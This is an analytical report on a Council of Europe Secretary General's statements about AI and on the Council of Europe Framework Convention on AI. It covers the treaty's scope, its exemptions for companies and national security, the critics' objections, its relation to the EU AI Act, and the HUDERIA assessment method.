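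The first was a set of guidelines on information and communication technology in elections, which member states had adopted in 2022. They advise governments on handling electoral data when registering voters, publishing election information online, and counting, processing and announcing results. She introduced them as a response to attacks on elections and as one of the organisation's "AI-related tools". The first description fits better, because a voter register needs protection whether or not an attacker uses AI. As she described them, the guidelines also do little about the deepfakes she had warned of at Bletchley Park, because a fabricated video of a candidate can mislead voters even if the register and the count are secure.

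The second was the European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in judicial systems, by the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body that works on how courts function. It asks five things of AI in the courts:

- it must respect people's fundamental rights;
- it must not discriminate;
- it must be secure and of good quality;
- its methods must be open to view, impartial and fair;
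- the people who use it must understand it and keep control of their choices.

Suppose a court uses software that suggests compensation for injured workers based on past judgments. The software could make awards more consistent, one of the benefits she named. But if courts had previously awarded women less for the same injury, it would probably repeat the pattern. Under the charter, the court should check for such discrimination and use reliable data, outsiders should be able to examine the method, and the judge should understand the suggestion and be free to reject it.

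Courts are bound by the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention, as she acknowledged in the speech, and not by the charter. The charter also predates her term, since the French ambassador had mentioned its publication at the round table in September 2019. She helped promote CEPEJ's work, and in October 2021 she opened a conference of justice ministers in Gödöllő, Hungary, that drew on it, according to the Council of Europe's *Digital technology and artificial intelligence on the agenda of justice ministers conference*. The charter is still used as a teaching text. CEPEJ presented it in June 2026 at a criminal law symposium in Bosnia and Herzegovina with more than 400 participants, according to the Council of Europe's *The CEPEJ promotes the ethical use of AI in the justice system* (2026).

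In Vilnius she used bias to explain why the general treaty needed such additions. She said governments should not only keep AI from discriminating but also use it to promote equality. A text on one subject can set out how an employment office should test its software, which a general duty of non-discrimination does not do. Her Women's Day statement had announced a non-binding instrument on equality and AI. In March 2026, about a year and a half after she left, CDO Magazine's *Council of Europe Issues New Guidance on AI Discrimination and Online Violence* (2026) reported that the Committee of Ministers had approved a recommendation on that subject, apparently the result of this work. Other plans disappeared from her speeches. In 2021 she had spoken of a binding instrument on autonomous vehicles and another text on AI in education, but she included neither in the tools she listed at Brdo.

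### What changed between 2019 and 2024

She changed most in how sure she was of the remedy. In a September 2019 speech she wanted to hear "whether there is more that can be done on AI" by governments together, and said that the technology's limits were "beyond our current understanding". She was also cautious in an undated foreword on CAHAI's work, which reuses several lines from that speech. She looked forward to the committee's findings and noted that earlier Council of Europe standards had become "global benchmarks", but she did not call for a treaty. By 2021 she supported a binding text, in 2023 she was asking other countries to help write it, and at Brdo she was "certain" that its ratification would be a landmark. Her position followed the member governments' decisions quite closely, and she became a firm advocate of a treaty once they had moved towards one.

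Her account of the dangers changed less. From the beginning, she warned about bias and wanted AI to promote equality. Her general concern about information became more specific as she began to cite election attacks and deepfakes. She did not mention chatbots or the large language models behind them in her speeches in Riga, Brdo and Vilnius, though all came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

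### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

The Bletchley Park summit was the most natural place for her to discuss whether people might lose control of AI. The British government had called it to plan the safe development of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, according to its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In the declaration they agreed on there, governments warned of possible catastrophic harm. In its summary of her contribution, the Council of Europe mentions the draft treaty, discrimination, cross-border challenges and deepfakes, but not loss of control or catastrophe. The summary is only five sentences long, so she may have said more.

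She did not discuss either subject in her speeches in Strasbourg (2019), Riga, Brdo and Vilnius, her two statements of 2021, her remarks at the UN or her Women's Day statement. She came closest in July 2021, when she said technology could replace human input and create "grey areas" about who was responsible for its failures. That is a problem of legal liability, and it arises even with a simple system that a person can switch off. In Vilnius she spoke of preventing AI from "going off the rails", by which she meant breaching the Council of Europe's standards.

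She may have gone further in other speeches. The Council of Europe's *Speeches 2021* (2021) lists her address in Gödöllő and another that October at a Hungarian conference on AI regulation. She also spoke that December at the opening of a round table on AI and the rule of law, according to the Council's *Athens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and Rule of Law* (2021).

The Council of Europe's remit excludes national defence, which partly explains this emphasis. Other speakers at events connected with the organisation nevertheless took a wider view. Germany's foreign minister, Maas (2021), warned of weapons that kill without human control in *Speech by Federal Foreign Minster Heiko Maas at the virtual conference*. After Pejčinović Burić had left office, her former deputy Berge, in *Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence organised by PACE*, quoted Stephen Hawking's warning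 that powerful AI would be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Human rights law could have covered such dangers, because a catastrophe caused by AI would threaten the right to life. Pejčinović Burić described climate change as a risk to that right in Riga, just after her remarks on AI.

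## Does the treaty bind companies and security services as she suggested?

Under the treaty, each government chooses whether to apply the safeguards to companies or address the risks in another way, and it may leave out national security altogether. In her Vilnius speech of June 2024, Pejčinović Burić said that the treaty obliged governments to provide safeguards and remedies, which would help prevent AI from "going off the rails" in both "the private and the public sectors". She called it "a strong text" and, in the Council of Europe's announcement of the signing that September, "strong and balanced". A listener could easily have concluded that the same safeguards would apply to a bank as to a ministry.

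### What the parties must do

The treaty's text, reproduced in an August 2024 document of the Council of the European Union, places duties on its parties, which are states and the EU. A company has no duties under it until a party imposes them. Most articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so its existing laws may be enough. According to the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), which is an aid to understanding the treaty and is not binding, guidance, circulars and other non-binding measures can also count. Measures should match the severity and likelihood of harm, so a government can demand much more of a system that assesses asylum claims than of a spam filter.

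The treaty first requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and to seek to protect democratic institutions and people's ability to form opinions freely. It then sets out seven principles, most in a sentence or two: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The article on equality also commits parties to measures for overcoming inequalities, which fits Pejčinović Burić's wish that AI should promote equality as well as avoid bias.

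Under the articles on remedies, someone affected by an AI-assisted decision should be able to get enough information to contest it and to complain to a competent authority. But a party must provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations". The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine is also qualified, since a party need only "seek to ensure" this "as appropriate for the context".

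The treaty requires each party to have the risks of AI systems assessed and reduced throughout the systems' lives. Where appropriate, this includes testing a system before its first use and listening to the people it may harm. The treaty does not itself ban any use of AI, and each party decides which uses are incompatible with human rights.

*Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) describes how compliance with the treaty is supervised. Ævarsdóttir was the Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur on the treaty and had attended several of the negotiators' plenary meetings. Each party must set up or designate at least one national body to oversee compliance, and must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can identify problems and make non-binding recommendations.

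The treaty creates no new human rights. Schneider (2024), in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, described its purpose as ensuring that existing protections also apply to AI. The treaty's practical value therefore lies mostly in its procedures, such as documentation, risk assessment and complaints, so it matters whose AI they cover.

### Article 3, clause by clause

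Parties to the treaty must apply it to AI used by public authorities and by private bodies acting on their behalf. Public authorities include every level of government, down to municipalities, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. The treaty also covers private contractors, such as a company that uses AI to process benefit claims for a government.

For private companies not acting on behalf of public authorities, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it declares to the Secretary General how it will do so. It can apply the treaty's main chapters, II to VI, to these companies, or it can take "other appropriate measures". A government that chooses the second option still has a legal duty to act. According to the explanatory report, merely acknowledging the risks is not enough, but voluntary measures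 are acceptable and new legislation is not required. A party may also amend its declaration at any time, so a government that has extended the treaty to these companies could later withdraw the extension.

This choice was a late compromise. Ævarsdóttir recounts that in December 2023 one option in the draft still covered both companies and public bodies. Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, written before the last round of talks, reports that the United States proposed no binding rules for the private sector, and that Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom agreed. By then the negotiators were considering an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them, and an opt-in, under which it would bind only the public sector. The EU and civil society groups wanted the opt-out, while the Swiss delegation sided with the United States. The final text has no default, and every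 government must declare its choice. As part of the same bargain, the negotiators added the duty to report to the other parties.

A party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whoever carries them out, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service can also fall outside it. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption. The exemption comes with the understanding that the activities will comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. In a Council of Europe member state, a person under surveillance can still complain of a breach of privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights, but the AI treaty would not require the government to assess the system's risks beforehand or report on them afterwards.

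According to the explanatory report, the treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It also covers "dual use" systems when an authority uses them for purposes other than national security.

The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Laboratory experiments on artificial data would normally be exempt, but a trial on real benefit claimants would probably be covered. Once a system is available, its design and development should in principle comply too.

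The treaty unconditionally excludes matters relating to national defence. The exclusion's wording comes from the Council of Europe's Statute. Other international law still applies to military AI.

### One hiring system in two states

The explanatory report lists recruitment among the uses that can affect rights. For example, a retailer might use software that ranks job applicants and gives low scores to women who have taken career breaks.

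State A has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to companies. It must adopt measures so that someone assesses the software's risks and documents how it works. A rejected applicant should be able to learn enough to contest the decision and should have an authority to complain to, perhaps a labour inspectorate. State A can decide the details, including how heavily to penalise a retailer that ignores the rules.

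State B has chosen "other appropriate measures". It publishes a voluntary code on hiring software and otherwise relies on its existing discrimination law. The applicant may still win a discrimination case, but if the retailer has ignored the code, she may have no documents showing how the software scored her. State B must report on its approach, and the other parties may recommend something stronger but cannot impose it.

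If State B's tax office buys the same software, the treaty applies in full, because the tax office is a public authority. If State B's intelligence service uses the software to recruit analysts, the government could try to invoke the security exemption. It would have to argue that the recruitment relates to protecting national security, and that argument is not difficult to make.

### What the critics said and how the negotiators replied

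The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly criticised the draft treaty four weeks before the foreign ministers adopted it. The Assembly's opinion of 18 April 2024, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), welcomed the draft but called its separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". The Assembly urged all member states to apply the main chapters to companies when they ratified. It approved the opinion unanimously, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*.

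The Forum on Information and Democracy, which works on rules for the online information space, made much the same complaint a week after the adoption in *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024). It regretted that companies were not covered automatically and thought the term "appropriate measures" was vague enough to let governments choose weak ones. It cited social media as a warning against leaving an important technology to private interests.

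Governments that opposed binding rules for companies argued that human rights treaties traditionally protect people from the state. The Assembly pointed out that, under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, states must also protect people from abuses by private actors. This argument is strong against a member state such as the United Kingdom, but weaker against Canada or Japan, which are not subject to the Court.

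The negotiators' more persuasive defence was that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. In June 2024, at the same Vilnius conference where Pejčinović Burić spoke, Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked what a binding treaty added if states could rely on companies to regulate themselves. David Fairchild, who had led Canada's delegation, replied that "half loaf is better than no loaf" and that later protocols could improve the treaty, according to a machine transcript in Digital Watch's *Main Topic 3* (2024). Mario Hernández Ramos, who had led Spain's delegation, said that some governments would accept only very general principles because they had no AI laws of their own yet. He saw no difficulty over companies in the EU, because it had the AI Act, and he trusted other countries to regulate.

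Schneider, who chaired both the negotiations and the panel, said most AI systems came from outside the EU, so the treaty had to appeal to non-EU countries. This is a reasonable case for compromise, but it depends on those countries joining. So far, none of the non-European states that negotiated the treaty has ratified it. Stoyanova (2025), a law scholar at Lund University, reviewed the available negotiating documents and found that the treaty's level of protection fell during drafting.

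Ævarsdóttir could have accepted a conditional opt-out for the private sector, but considered a full exemption for national security "completely unjustified". She pointed out that the Statute excludes defence from the Council of Europe's work, but not national security. The updated version of Convention 108, the data protection treaty, covers security services and allows exceptions. The Assembly similarly proposed that a government could restrict the AI treaty only where this was "necessary" to protect national security or defence. That is a much stricter test than the original wording, "related to", which the ministers kept.

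*Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), compared the treaty to an "(empty) eggshell". ECNL had represented the Conference of INGOs, the Council of Europe's body for international non-governmental organisations, in the talks. It objected to the security exemption, vague wording such as "seek to ensure" in the duties, and the absence of health and the environment from the list of principles.

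In the closest thing to an official reply on security, the drafters note in the explanatory report that existing human rights treaties already govern security work. The Conference of INGOs had anticipated this argument, telling the Assembly that if the AI treaty only applies existing rights to a new technology, there is no reason to exempt security services, which must respect those rights anyway. The Conference's argument seems right, unless governments were mainly trying to avoid the treaty's paperwork and outside scrutiny. On the vague language, Schneider told the Vilnius panel that the treaty was clear about what governments had to do and let them choose how. That description fits the article on risk assessment better than a duty to "seek to ensure" something, which is also vague about the result.

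Three days before the negotiators finished, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2024) issued a statement calling the draft a possible "missed opportunity". It objected to any limitation of the treaty to the public sector, and the final text partly met that objection by requiring governments to at least address the risks from companies. The EDPS also objected to the lack of "red lines" prohibiting the most dangerous uses, and cited the Council of Europe's own protocol against human cloning as a model. The final text did not meet this second objection.

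Schneider often compares AI to engines, for example in ITU's *AI Governance Day*. Countries regulate engines according to what the engines do. The comparison is a good argument against banning a technology as a whole, but the EDPS wanted bans on particular uses, which are compatible with Schneider's approach.

The critics also disputed the "open and inclusive approach" that Pejčinović Burić praised at the signing. Ævarsdóttir wrote that the small drafting group settled the final compromises on scope too late for the plenary to have a real debate. Swissinfo cited a Euractiv report in which people familiar with the talks accused both Schneider and the Secretariat of favouring the United States and other observer countries. Schneider rejected this, saying every side accused him of neglecting its position. But he said in Vilnius that the Secretariat had shared his conviction that the treaty should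 have global reach. Pejčinović Burić's staff therefore supported the strategy behind the compromises, whether or not they favoured any country.

She defended the text only in general terms. In June she said that an "even handed, big-tent" process had "delivered", but she did not mention the choice over companies or the security exemption. The Parliamentary Assembly's *Secretary General’s question time at the Parliamentary Assembly* records that she named AI among the subjects on which the organisation was preparing new instruments. That was not a reply to the Assembly's objections, and she does not appear to have answered the critics directly. Her remark about the private sector is literally defensible, since every party must do something about the risks from companies. But she left out what her audience most needed to know, that the safeguards she had just described might not apply to companies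 at all.

### Is the treaty the EU AI Act "going global"?

On the day of the signing, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, wrote that "Europe's AI Act is going global", according to Leblanc's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*. Pejčinović Burić made no such claim in the remarks Leblanc quotes, where she called the treaty open and potentially global without comparing it with the Act. She did not mention the Act in her June speech either.

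Von der Leyen's description is misleading, because the two texts work quite differently:

| | Framework Convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | States and the EU, which decide how to deal with companies | Companies and public bodies that develop, supply or use AI |
| Enforcement | National oversight bodies, and reports to the other parties | National authorities and the EU's AI Office, with fines |
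| Bans | None; each party considers whether it needs any | A list of prohibited practices, such as social scoring |
| Where it applies | In the territory of its parties, in Europe or elsewhere, once in force | In the EU, including to foreign suppliers that sell there |
| National security | A party may leave it out | The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for it |

Under the Act, a company that uses a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The treaty does not oblige Canada or Japan to copy this rule. Fairchild told the Vilnius panel that European law was "not interesting to Canada" when it signed an international treaty. Cepeda and Cunha (2026), the European Parliament's rapporteurs on the treaty, described the relationship better in *Recommendation on the draft Council decision*. They called the treaty an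 international baseline and said the Act sets a higher and more detailed level of protection. They also noted that the Act requires people to be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, while the treaty has no such explicit requirement.

In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the governments approved a declaration that the EU will apply Chapters II to VI of the treaty to companies through the Act. Other EU laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, may also help apply them. This is the choice the Assembly had wanted, but it gives companies no duties beyond those in EU law.

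The EU then postponed some of the most important of those duties. It ratified the treaty in May 2026, and an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The Omnibus banned more practices and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But it also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. The rules for employment, education, migration and several other fields will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys will apply from 2 August 2028. The EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus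 for AI approved*.

An EU country has adopted rules like State A's, but not all of them apply yet. Data protection and discrimination law already cover the hiring software of the retailer in the example, while the Act's high-risk requirements are a year away. If enough countries ratify the treaty soon, it could take effect several months before those requirements do.

The EU's decision does little to address the concerns of critics of the security exemption, because it instructs the Commission not to discuss or take positions on national security uses of AI in the Conference of the Parties. The EU will seek 27 votes there, one for each member state. If it does not get them, the Commission should propose that the member states join the treaty individually alongside the EU. The EU could therefore have great influence over how strictly the parties examine one another's treatment of companies,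 but it does not intend to use that influence on security services.

States outside the EU have to work out their own approach. Switzerland held a workshop in October 2025 on how to carry out the treaty, and its federal justice office (Bundesamt für Justiz) prepared *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025) for it.

### HUDERIA, the promised tool

In Vilnius, Pejčinović Burić promised "tools to evaluate the implementation of the new Convention" by the end of 2025. She probably meant HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence had to develop it alongside the treaty. The Alan Turing Institute in London worked on it, and Canada contributed a case study from its immigration department, Fairchild said.

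HUDERIA has four main parts. An organisation first examines a system's purpose and setting to decide whether the system needs a full assessment. It then consults the people the system may affect, assesses how serious and how likely the harms are, and draws up a plan to prevent or reduce them. It repeats the work as the system or its use changes. The retailer, for example, would identify hiring as a sensitive use, talk to applicants and staff, and test whether the software unfairly penalised applicants for career breaks. It might then remove career breaks from the scoring and have a person review low scores.

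The Council of Europe kept to her timetable, producing the general methodology in 2024 and a more detailed model in 2025, although she had left before either was finished. In December 2025, her former deputy Berge said in *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary* that both public and private organisations could use HUDERIA, and that training extended to partners in Asia, Africa and the Americas.

HUDERIA is a sensible way to carry out the treaty's article on risk assessment, but Pejčinović Burić described it imprecisely. It evaluates AI systems, not whether a government has kept its promises under the treaty, which is a matter for the national oversight bodies and the Conference of the Parties. HUDERIA is also voluntary, so it fills the gap in the treaty's coverage of companies only where a government requires it or a company chooses to adopt it.
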